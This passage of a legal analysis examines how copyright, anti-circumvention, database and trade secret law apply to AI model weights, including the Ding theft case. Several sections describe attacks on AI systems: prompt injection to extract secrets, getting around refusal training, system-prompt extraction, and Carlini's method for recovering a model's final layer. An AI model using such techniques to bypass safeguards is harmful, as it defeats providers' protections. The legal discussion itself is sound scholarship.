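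The German decisions are also stricter about the consequences of memorisation. In the Suno case, the court held that the text-mining exception does not cover any training on copyrighted works if the state of the art cannot prevent memorisation. Developers usually cannot predict exactly which works a model will memorise, so the ruling could make the exception much less useful than Open Future suggested after the OpenAI decision.

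### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice could resolve some of this for the EU in *Like Company v. Google*, its first case about generative AI. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher of news websites, claims that Google used the publisher's articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced those articles in answers to users. It relies on a special right that protects press publishers against online uses of their publications.

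An advocate general advises the Court on how to decide a case, and the judges often follow the advice but are not bound by it. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November, advised the Court to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical. Nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an online use of a press publication. Szpunar still discussed the copying during training and, under a separate heading, the trained model, but reserved the right to refine some of these views in later cases.

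According to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Szpunar thinks the text-mining exception generally permits training if the developer had lawful access to the works, which rules out obvious pirate sites. That is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's position in the Suno case. The Court may never decide this, because if it follows Szpunar, it will rule only on chatbots that retrieve articles while answering, and such a chatbot can infringe whatever its weights contain. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

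### The American position

An American appeals court interpreted "article" much more narrowly than Smith did, in a case about importing digital models of teeth. The Tariff Act of 1930 lets the International Trade Commission act against imported "articles that infringe" an American patent or copyright. ClearCorrect made plastic teeth aligners. An affiliate in Pakistan designed digital models of each patient's teeth and sent them over the internet to Texas, where ClearCorrect printed them and moulded the aligners. Align Technology, which held patents on a similar process, persuaded the Commission to order ClearCorrect to stop importing the models.

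In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit held 2–1 that "articles" in the Tariff Act of 1930 means material things and does not include electronic transmissions. The majority relied on dictionaries from around the time of the Act and on the International Trade Commission's power to have goods stopped at the border, which makes little sense for a file sent over the internet. Judge Newman dissented, arguing that Congress meant to cover every form of unfair import trade, including forms that did not yet exist.

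Under this decision, the Commission could not block weights that an American company downloads from abroad, even if they contained a complete novel. It might be able to block the same file if it arrived on a drive. The novel's publisher could still sue the company under ordinary copyright law, because downloading weights that contain the novel makes a copy of it on a disk in the United States.

The US Copyright Act's definition of copies resembles the German test in that a work may be perceived "directly or with the aid of a machine or device". Whether a work is fixed in the weights is still disputed. In a May 2025 draft report on AI training, the US Copyright Office saw a strong argument that copying weights infringes the right of reproduction in works the model has memorised, if the weights retain substantial protected expression.

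Trial judges have responded differently depending on the claim. In 2023 Judge Chhabria dismissed as "nonsensical" a claim by Kadrey and other authors that Meta's Llama models were themselves adaptations of their books. The authors had not explained how Llama recast any particular book. In 2024 Judge Orrick let a group of artists proceed with a claim that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures in mathematical form.

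Even if weights are a copy, an American developer can argue fair use, a defence that depends partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. Chhabria accepted that defence for Meta's training in 2025, in a case where the evidence showed that Llama would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. A developer whose model could return whole chapters would have a weaker case. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on Westlaw material (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). The infringement in that case was the copying done for training, and no American appeals court appears to have decided whether weights that retain a work are a copy of it.

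## Whether anti-circumvention law protects weights

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute makes it unlawful to break a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even if the person who breaks it copies nothing. Congress added the section in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly to protect films, music and software. AI developers also use digital locks when they encrypt weights files, make customers log in, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. Section 1201 covers such a measure only if it protects a copyrighted work, and weights may not be one.

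### What section 1201 prohibits

The basic ban, in section 1201(a)(1), has three elements: a copyrighted work, a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to it, and an act of circumvention. A measure controls access if it ordinarily requires people to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password is information, and decryption is a process. Circumvention means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

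Section 1201(a)(2) separately bans supplying tools designed or marketed mainly for getting past access controls. Section 1201(b) covers tools for defeating measures that limit what people can do with a work they can already access, such as copying it. This difference mattered in a 2026 ruling on Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes search results, for getting past SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking bots. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court held that SearchGuard is an access control because it does not limit how people use content once they have it. Reddit's claim under section 1201(a)(2) survived, but its claim under section 1201(b) failed. Encrypting a weights file likewise controls access to it but does not stop anyone who decrypts the file from copying it.

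Courts disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement to violate section 1201. The Federal Circuit required a connection in 2004, when a maker of garage-door openers sued a rival over its remote control. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in 2010, and the SerpApi court found it unnecessary to choose. On either view, the plaintiff needs a copyrighted work, so section 1201 does not protect a list of temperature readings, however strongly it is encrypted.

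### Whether a developer owns a copyright in its weights

American copyright requires an original work by a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the Copyright Office's refusal. Its opinion, reprinted in Picker's *Copyright* (2025), cites the Office's practice of refusing works that a machine produces "randomly or automatically" without creative input from a person. Bilzin Sumberg's *Authorship Requirement of AI Copyright* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which left open how much a machine may contribute to a human's work.

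A developer can answer that its engineers choose the training data, design the architecture, and correct the model over many rounds. Kluwer Copyright Blog says such high-level control might amount to authorship but questions whether it is closely enough linked to the resulting weights. The doubt seems justified. A photographer can see roughly what a picture will show, even without placing every grain. An engineer who trains the same architecture on the same data from a different random starting point gets different numbers, and has no reason to prefer one set as better expressed. The engineer's creative choices mostly affect what the model does, and American copyright does not cover processes, systems or methods of operation.

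The statutory definition of a computer program may be broad enough to include weights, but a program still needs a human author for copyright protection. Even the network whose weights most resemble a program, the Breakout player that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly, had an AI model as its immediate author.

Kluwer Copyright Blog considers the functional nature of weights a harder obstacle. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that expression is not original where technical function dictates it, and each weight is a number that can be expressed only as that number. Many different sets of weights would perform a task about equally well, so function arguably does not dictate any particular set. This weakens the argument about function, but the weights still lack an author because nobody chose between the sets.

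English law is more favourable to developers. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation, and literary works include computer programs. A developer could easily satisfy that rule, but would still have to show that the weights were a program and were original. The British government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

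No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are copyrightable. Under existing legal authority, the weights of a normally trained model probably are not, and in that case section 1201 does not protect them in their own right.

A developer might instead rely on a copyrighted work stored alongside the weights. If it encrypts the weights and its own inference code in a single file, anyone who decrypts the file also circumvents an access control on the code. That argument fails if the code is freely available elsewhere. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit held that a printer maker's authentication system did not control access to a program that any buyer could read straight from the printer. Memorised songs or novels in the weights would not help the developer either, because an access control must operate with the copyright owner's authority, and the owners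 of those works have not given it.

### The EU database right

EU law has a separate right for databases that does not require creativity. It belongs to anyone based in the EU who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents, and it lasts 15 years. A database is a collection of independent materials, arranged systematically or methodically, that people can access individually. The EU's rules against circumvention cover locks on these databases as well as on copyrighted works. A French developer whose weights qualified for the database right could therefore sue over a broken lock without identifying a human author.

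The materials in a database must be separable without losing their informative value. A football fixture list meets this condition because the date of one match is useful without the others. A single weight, such as 0.0173, is not informative on its own. Kluwer Copyright Blog concludes that the definition of a database is broad enough to include weights. It relies on a later decision that a topographical map can be a database, in which the Court of Justice looked at the value of extracted material to interested third parties. But the third parties who value weights want the whole file, or at least a large working part of it. An individual number is easy to locate in the file, but that does not make it informative.

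The investment condition is probably harder to meet. The Court of Justice counts money spent on finding and collecting existing materials, but not money spent on creating new ones. If a developer spends €5 million gathering and cleaning text and €95 million on training, the €5 million is an investment in the training dataset, which may well be a database, but the €95 million creates numbers that did not exist before. Kluwer Copyright Blog suggests that weights represent information already present in the data, or that training is a way of structuring and presenting that information. Both readings are strained, given that in 2004 the Court refused to count what a horse-racing body spent on drawing up lists of runners, which were far closer to the underlying information than weights are to their training text.

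If the right applied, it could give developers considerable control over others' models. A company that fine-tuned protected weights might still be reusing a substantial part of the original database, and its changes might start a new 15-year term. American developers would not benefit, because the right is limited to people and companies based in the EU.

### Encryption, logins and refusals

The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Register's Recommendation* (2024) is the most detailed official analysis of how section 1201 applies to AI models. In it, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter examined several common restrictions on hosted models. Her views do not bind courts. The table applies the tests she used and adds encryption of the weights file, which she did not consider.

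| Measure | Does it control access? | What is behind it? | Likely position under section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of a weights file | Yes | Weights, and any code stored with them | Protected only if the contents include a copyrighted work |
| Login for a hosted model | Yes | Interface and other programs, some probably copyrighted | Covers breaking the login system, but probably not misusing a valid account |
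| Limit on how often a user may send requests | Probably not | Unclear | Restrains behaviour |
| Refusal training | Probably not | Usually an answer that does not exist yet | Restrains behaviour |

Encryption fits the statute best because the definition of circumvention mentions decryption. Even with encryption, the statute does not cover a common kind of theft, since an employee who is allowed to work with the decrypted weights and takes a copy home has not decrypted anything without authority.

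Perlmutter called a login system a "paradigmatic example" of an access control. But most district courts have held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention, because the system checked the password and worked as designed. She therefore concluded that section 1201 does not stop a banned researcher from opening a new account. It is also unclear which work the login protects. A hosted service includes several programs, such as the interface and the filters, and Perlmutter doubted that users ever access the model behind them.

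A developer could reply that users gain access to the running service. In the 2010 Ninth Circuit case, anti-cheating software for the game *World of Warcraft* controlled access to the live game world, even though players already had the game's code on their computers. The comparison only partly holds, because human artists and writers made the contents of that world, whereas a chatbot's answers may have no human author.

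Refusal training lacks most of the features of a lock. It updates a model's weights to make the model less likely to produce harmful text. No password or process unlocks the refused answer, and the U.S. Copyright Office pointed out that a nearly infinite variety of other requests gets through. Perlmutter found that prompts written to get around a refusal are processed like any other prompts, so they probably do not bypass anything in the statutory sense. She also doubted that fine-tuning counts as bypassing, partly because researchers had found that harmless further training can weaken refusals by accident.

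The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that Perlmutter had to consult, disagreed on one point. Providers usually give their models a system prompt, a set of written instructions that users do not see. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), NTIA argued that inducing a model to reveal those instructions is circumvention if the provider has trained it to keep them secret. The argument for circumvention is stronger here than for most refusals, because a person may have written the hidden text and could own a copyright in it. NTIA still has to explain what information or process the model requires from an authorised reader.

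### The lawsuits so far

Most of the recent cases concern how AI companies obtained training data, but the courts interpret the same definitions. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of ignoring robots.txt files, which ask automated crawlers to stay away from a website. According to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI* (2025), Judge Stein dismissed the circumvention claim in December 2025, comparing the files to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". By contrast, internetcases' *AI model training case raising DMCA anticircumvention issues moves forward* reports that record companies may proceed against the music generator Udio over its alleged copying of songs from YouTube. The judge found it plausible that YouTube's technical measures control access.

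The Ziff Davis decision helped OpenAI as a defendant, but it could hurt a developer that sues someone for bypassing its guardrails. A system prompt that tells a model to keep its instructions secret is also a written request, though it is addressed to the model. Training makes the model more likely to comply, so the prompt falls somewhere between a request and a technical barrier.

*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* could have tested this directly. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor and Louis Mullie in Massachusetts in February 2025. It alleged that they entered the service with stolen credentials and used dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs meant to make a model disregard its instructions, to extract trade secrets. It sued under trade secret law, computer-misuse law and the DMCA, and also claimed breach of contract and unfair competition.

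In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway argued its app was older than OpenEvidence's product and that OpenEvidence had itself opened accounts on Pathway's platform under false pretences. The court never ruled. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that the withdrawal was without prejudice, which leaves OpenEvidence free to sue again, and that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case.

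Doximity moved to dismiss that case in September 2025, according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). No ruling appears to have been published. The DMCA claim against Pathway looked weaker than the others. If the credentials worked, most courts would not call their use circumvention, and Perlmutter's analysis would defeat much of the argument about prompts. OpenEvidence's lawyer, Stephen Broome, emphasised trade secret and computer-misuse law in defending the company's approach.

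### The exemption that researchers asked for

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, on the Register's recommendation. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, which represents security companies, and a group of academics asked for the exemption to cover research into "trustworthiness" more generally, including discrimination, sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research.

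Perlmutter agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she recommended refusing the exemption. The researchers had to show that section 1201 was preventing their work, but the U.S. Copyright Office found that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own services. One study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts to get round its safeguards. Midjourney banned Reid Southen, who was investigating whether its image generator copied films, but Southen opened two more accounts and completed the project. An exemption would not have stopped either company from closing an account.

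Perlmutter also worried that an exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal. The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, told reporters that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed this reasoning because researchers threatened with a DMCA lawsuit can now cite it. The Center also warned that researchers still have no safe harbour and that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

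An existing exemption for good-faith security research covers some of this research. It applies to computer programs on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner has authorised the work, when the purpose is to find or fix security flaws. Testing a chatbot's answers for racial bias may not count as looking for a security flaw, and a company that objects to the research will not authorise it. NTIA asked Perlmutter to read the exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, but she declined. The exemption permits only the act of circumvention, so the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools still applies.

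For the next round, the Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a full review. The Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes security research among the exemptions put forward for renewal. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters of new or expanded exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026 and opponents by 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. To succeed where the 2024 petition failed, AI researchers would need evidence that section 1201 itself had stopped a project.

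### Does the law hinder researchers more than thieves?

The anti-circumvention law, section 1201, probably deters researchers more than thieves. Someone who steals weights for a foreign government is already breaking more serious laws and is unlikely to care about this one. A university researcher works under a real name, publishes the methods used, and has an employer that worries about lawsuits. The statute allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court treated each of 10,000 test prompts as a separate act, the minimum would normally be $2 million. A university's lawyers might reject a project over that risk even if they expected to win.

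Nevertheless, there is little evidence that section 1201 deters research on hosted models. Perlmutter found no specific example of research abandoned because of the law, and many researchers had tested commercial chatbots without apparent trouble. Researchers rarely announce that they have dropped a project, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that the law has no effect, but it does suggest that account suspensions matter more. Researchers often prefer open-weight models to avoid those suspensions.

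The claim is more convincing for models inside devices. Suppose a phone stores a model in an encrypted file, together with copyrighted code that is not available elsewhere. The phone's owner wants to test whether the model treats some dialects worse than others. Decrypting the file could violate section 1201, and the security exemption might not apply because the purpose is to study bias. The same ban applies to thieves, but it is much more likely to deter researchers.

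### Contracts and computer-misuse law

Most of the legal risk would remain without section 1201. A provider's terms of use can forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, whether or not copyright protects the weights. The provider can immediately close a violator's account and sue for breach of contract. However, a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so a hacker who never opened an account usually hasn't breached it.

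The main American computer-misuse statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits unauthorised access to computers, whether or not the material on them is copyrighted. Someone who breaks into a server and copies weights can therefore violate it even if the weights fit no recognised category of property. Its effect on researchers is less certain. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not exceed authorised access by searching a database for an improper purpose, because he was entitled to use it. By that reasoning, a customer who only asks a hosted model forbidden questions probably does not violate the provision the Court interpreted.

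Returning after a ban is riskier. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company acted without authorisation when it continued to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. On Perlmutter's reading, a banned researcher who opens a new account may be safe under section 1201, but they may still face a computer-misuse claim. The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover research into bias. A provider could remove much of this risk by promising in its terms not to suspend or sue researchers who follow agreed rules.

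Neither a contract nor computer-misuse law gives a developer a general right against a stranger who later receives a copy of its weights. Without copyright or a database right, the developer has to rely mainly on having kept the weights secret.

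## Weights as trade secrets and stolen property

Older American theft statutes apply poorly to copying a weights file, because the owner still has a working model afterward. Trade secret law applies better, because it protects information from people who acquire it dishonestly. But the protection lasts only while the information stays secret, and it generally does not stop anyone from learning what a model can do by querying it.

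### Source code as stolen goods

Sergey Aleynikov wrote software for Goldman Sachs's high-frequency trading system. On his last day at the firm, in June 2009, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the system's source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He was about to join a start-up that planned to build a rival system. A jury convicted him under two federal statutes, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals reversed both convictions in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012).

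The National Stolen Property Act makes it a crime to move stolen "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money" worth at least $5,000 across a state or national border. In United States v. Aleynikov, the court held that code uploaded over a network is not "goods". Aleynikov had taken no physical object from Goldman Sachs and had not deprived the bank of the use of its code. He later carried part of the code to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive, but the Act still didn't apply because the code had to be a good when he stole it.

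The Second Circuit judges also cited a 1998 case in which another court called the codes truckers used to obtain money transfers "simply sequences of digits". That phrase fits model weights even better than source code. The Second Circuit treated the theft of a physical object differently in *United States v. Agrawal*, where it upheld the conviction of a man who had printed a bank's trading code and taken the paper home. An employee who leaves a laboratory with weights on one of its drives may therefore have stolen goods, even though uploading the same weights would not be theft of goods.

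Aleynikov's other conviction was under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which concerns trade secrets and does not require the stolen property to be goods. But its section on commercial theft required the secret to relate to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Goldman did not sell or license its trading system, so the court found that the system was not such a product.

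Congress amended the section in December 2012 to cover any product or service used in, or intended for use in, interstate or foreign commerce. A developer that offers only hosted access to a model never puts the weights on the market, so under the old wording a thief could have made Aleynikov's argument. Under the new wording, the weights relate to a service that the developer sells. Coverage is less certain for a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, though prosecutors could argue that the model helps develop products intended for sale.

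### The New York prosecution

New York then prosecuted Aleynikov under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction or representation" of secret scientific material. The law's definition of such material begins with samples, cultures and micro-organisms and extends to any article or device that records "a scientific or technical process, invention or formula" (quoted in Waisnor 2018, *Another Decision In Goldman Code Theft Case*).

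A jury convicted Aleynikov, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. According to Orrick's *To Be or Not to Be* (2018), the judge reasoned that code on a computer is not tangible until someone prints it. An appeals court reinstated the verdict because the law requires the copy to be tangible, not the code itself. New York's highest court unanimously agreed in May 2018. Judge Eugene Fahey explained that copying information onto a hard drive physically changes the drive and that the resulting representation "occupies space", according to Courthouse News.

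Fahey's reasoning would cover weights on a thief's server, since every stored copy occupies part of a disk. Prosecutors would still have to show that weights record a technical process or formula. Weights plausibly do, because they determine the calculations the model performs, even if nobody can read the process from the file.

### What the Defend Trade Secrets Act requires

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. It covers scientific, technical and business information, "whether tangible or intangible", however it is stored. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

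Misappropriation means acquiring, using or disclosing a secret by improper means or in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage, and breaking or inducing someone else to break a duty of secrecy. They do not include independent discovery or reverse engineering, which is working out how something functions by studying it.

Closed weights meet this definition more easily than they meet most of the others, because it doesn't matter whether weights are software or data, whether a person can read them, or whether they have a human author. Their value is also easy to explain, because a rival with a copy can avoid the cost of training a comparable model. But if a free open-weight model later outperforms a closed one, hardly anyone would pay for the closed model's weights, and its developer might struggle to prove that their secrecy still has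 value.

The Act also lets developers sue a stranger who received the weights from a thief and knew, or had reason to know, that they were stolen. Contract and computer-misuse law usually do not allow this. Fine-tuning the stolen model or rounding its weights would not necessarily protect the stranger, since the Act covers use of a secret as well as exact copying. But either change would make the developer's case harder to prove, because the altered and original files might have few numbers in common.

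The Defend Trade Secrets Act can apply to conduct abroad if an act furthering the misappropriation took place in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed Motorola to recover damages for a Chinese competitor's foreign sales on that basis.

Secrecy measures have to be reasonable, not perfect. A developer can share weights with a cloud provider that promises confidentiality, and it can answer millions of customers' questions without showing any of them the weights. Selling a device that contains the model is riskier. A buyer may take the device apart, and if they recover the weights without breaking a contract, the Act treats that as lawful reverse engineering. (Section 1201 might still forbid decrypting the file.)

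### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, is the best-known person convicted of stealing AI trade secrets in the United States, but he did not steal model weights, as far as the charges show. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of secrets:

- the internal specifications of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs;
- the design of TPU machines and systems;
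- software for managing TPUs;
- the design of machines built around another company's graphics chips;
- software for managing those machines;
- the design of a chip for Google's custom network card;
- software for that network card.

Trade secret law has long protected technical documents like these. Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about the AI models that ran on this equipment, but the indictment does not list any model among the secrets.

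Google used guards, cameras and badge readers, logged file transfers, limited sensitive files to staff who needed them, and made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. If an employee's badge and network login appeared in different places, a system alerted the security team.

Ding got round these measures by pasting Google's files into the Apple Notes program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs, and uploading those to a personal account. A colleague scanned Ding's badge in California while Ding was in China. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 files. In December 2023, after Google noticed a smaller upload, he signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Google discovered the earlier uploads only late that month. The notes method would not work for a two-terabyte weights file, but a signed statement that copies of the weights had been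 destroyed would be no more reliable than Ding's.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding had founded a company in Shanghai and applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but Chhabria thought this suggested at most that he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

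The theft convictions stood, and each carried a maximum of ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

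An employee who takes a model's weights to start a company in Shanghai could be guilty of theft, but under the espionage ruling, prosecutors could not rely on the company's location or its hopes of selling to the state to prove espionage. The 2012 amendment helped the theft charges. Google used much of this infrastructure internally and rented part of it to customers, so the indictment refers to a "product and service" used in commerce.

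### When stolen weights become public

A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection for them. If a thief publishes them, the thief remains liable for the theft, but the developer may lose its rights against everyone else. Information that anyone can download is readily ascertainable, even if nobody who downloads it understands the numbers.

The best precedent concerns DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program at issue in *Corley*. The DVD industry's licensing body sued Andrew Bunner for posting the program, which it believed had come from someone who misused a trade secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an order against Bunner because so many people had already posted the program that its contents were no longer secret. The court added that a trade secret posted online may keep its protection if the posting is obscure, brief or otherwise limited.

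A developer that discovers a leak within an hour might be able to stop the first few recipients, but after a week of copying it probably could not stop the thousandth, even if that person knew the file was stolen. In March 2023, someone leaked Meta's first Llama model through a public download link, about a week after Meta had given the weights to approved researchers. Meta sent copyright takedown notices, although it was doubtful that Meta held a copyright in the weights.

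This rule is harsher for weights than for many other secrets. A leaked chip design is useful only to someone who can build the chip, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a leaked model. But if stolen information stayed legally secret after it became public, every researcher who downloaded a popular model would need to know whether any earlier copy had been stolen.

### Is distillation misappropriation?

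Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model without taking its weights, so a trade secret plaintiff has to identify some other secret that the distiller obtained and the improper means used to obtain it.

Both are difficult to show. The provider sells its answers to customers, so individual answers are not secret from those who receive them. Studying a product to learn what it does is the usual form of reverse engineering. The provider has a better claim if the questioner tricks the model into revealing something the provider hides, such as the model's private instructions or full reasoning. OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway raised a claim of this kind but ended before any ruling.

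Providers could cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020) against distillers. Compulife let the public request life insurance quotes from its website, and a hacker working for a competitor used a program to collect millions of them. An appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could lawfully request any single quote, because a robot can collect far more than a person could. A distiller's automated questions look similar, but Compulife's secret was a database, and the scraper obtained a substantial part of it. A chatbot composes its answers on request, and even millions of them do not reproduce its weights.

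In unusual cases, questions can reveal actual weights. Carlini and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model's last layer multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to give each of the V tokens in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W × h

A language model's final layer, W, turns d internal numbers into a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. Since d is much smaller than V, the possible lists of scores occupy only a d-dimensional part of a V-dimensional space. Someone who collects more than d such lists can work out d and then recover W up to an unknown d × d transformation. For under $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted this layer, which is a small fraction of a model, from two small OpenAI models with d of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, but the extraction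 was legally reverse engineering, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act permits unless something else about the method is improper.

A customer who trains a competing model despite a ban in the terms of use may be in breach of contract. The breach does not automatically make the method improper under the Act, because promising not to compete is different from promising to keep a secret. Opening accounts under false names is closer to the "misrepresentation" that the Act lists as improper. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the terms are reliable, partly because federal copyright law may override contracts that restrict the use of uncopyrighted material.

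Ordinary distillation is probably not misappropriation under current law. There is a reasonable case for changing the law, since distillation can take much of a model's value at a small part of its cost. But a broad ban would also stop customers from comparing models or building compatible products, and would give developers a degree of control over published answers that trade secret law has never given any seller of a product.

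### The Senate's definition of unauthorised access

One proposal in Congress treats copying weights and distilling a model alike. On 13 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted amendment SA 6561 to S. 4784, the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the amendment defines "unauthorized access" to include copying model weights and "systematic querying or automated extraction designed to distill, replicate, or reconstruct model capabilities". The Senate ordered the amendment to lie on the table, meaning it could be considered later but had not been adopted.

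The definition supports an exemption from antitrust law, which otherwise discourages competitors from coordinating. Under the exemption, developers could share information about certain AI security risks, including unauthorised access that benefits China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. They could also agree to delay or limit a model's release to reduce those risks, if they notified the Attorney General first. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for security purposes. The definition would not make distillation a crime or let a developer sue over it.

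Ten days later, Schiff and Banks introduced a separate bill on the same subject, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) records that the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. House members introduced a companion bill, H.R. 9914, the same day. A summary of the bill from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), cites the White House's accusation that China runs "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Just Security supports the bill because developers may hesitate to act together against distillation if they fear antitrust liability.

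The amendment's wording could still matter if a later law borrowed it. Under *Van Buren*, a bad purpose does not turn permitted access into computer misuse, but the amendment would classify queries partly by what the person designed them to do. In an antitrust exemption, this wording only affects what companies may discuss, but in a criminal statute it could cover a paying customer, or a university group that tries to reproduce a model's abilities in order to study them.

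### Secrecy as a reason to refuse inspection

Trade secret law gives developers a reason to guard their weights, which also makes the weights harder for criminals and foreign governments to steal. But it also gives developers a reason to turn away outsiders, because showing weights or training methods to someone who has not promised confidentiality could end trade secret protection. Gauci explains in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the Act, an EU data-sharing law, gives nobody a way to get access to model weights, and that a pending proposal would strengthen one of the Act's trade secret grounds for refusing access.

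But the government can still inspect trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to the government's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property and that disclosing them may therefore require compensation. Monsanto had a claim over data it submitted while a statute promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after Congress changed the rules, because it then knew the terms when it applied for permission to sell.

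A government that wants to inspect models therefore has a strong position if it announces the conditions in advance and keeps what it learns confidential. Federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without authority. Requiring companies to publish this information is riskier. In 2002 an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public, because it took their trade secrets without compensation. Whether officials have a statutory power to inspect AI models is a separate question.

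Weights are also easier to inspect in confidence than a recipe, which an inspector will remember after reading it. Someone who tests a model for a month leaves with test results but cannot recite the weights. A developer can reasonably refuse to hand over a copy, but secrecy is a poor reason to refuse to let someone run the model on the developer's own machines.

### Whistleblowers and courts

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The Act also protects disclosures in court documents filed under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they lose the right to extra damages and legal fees from an employee who did not receive the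 notice.

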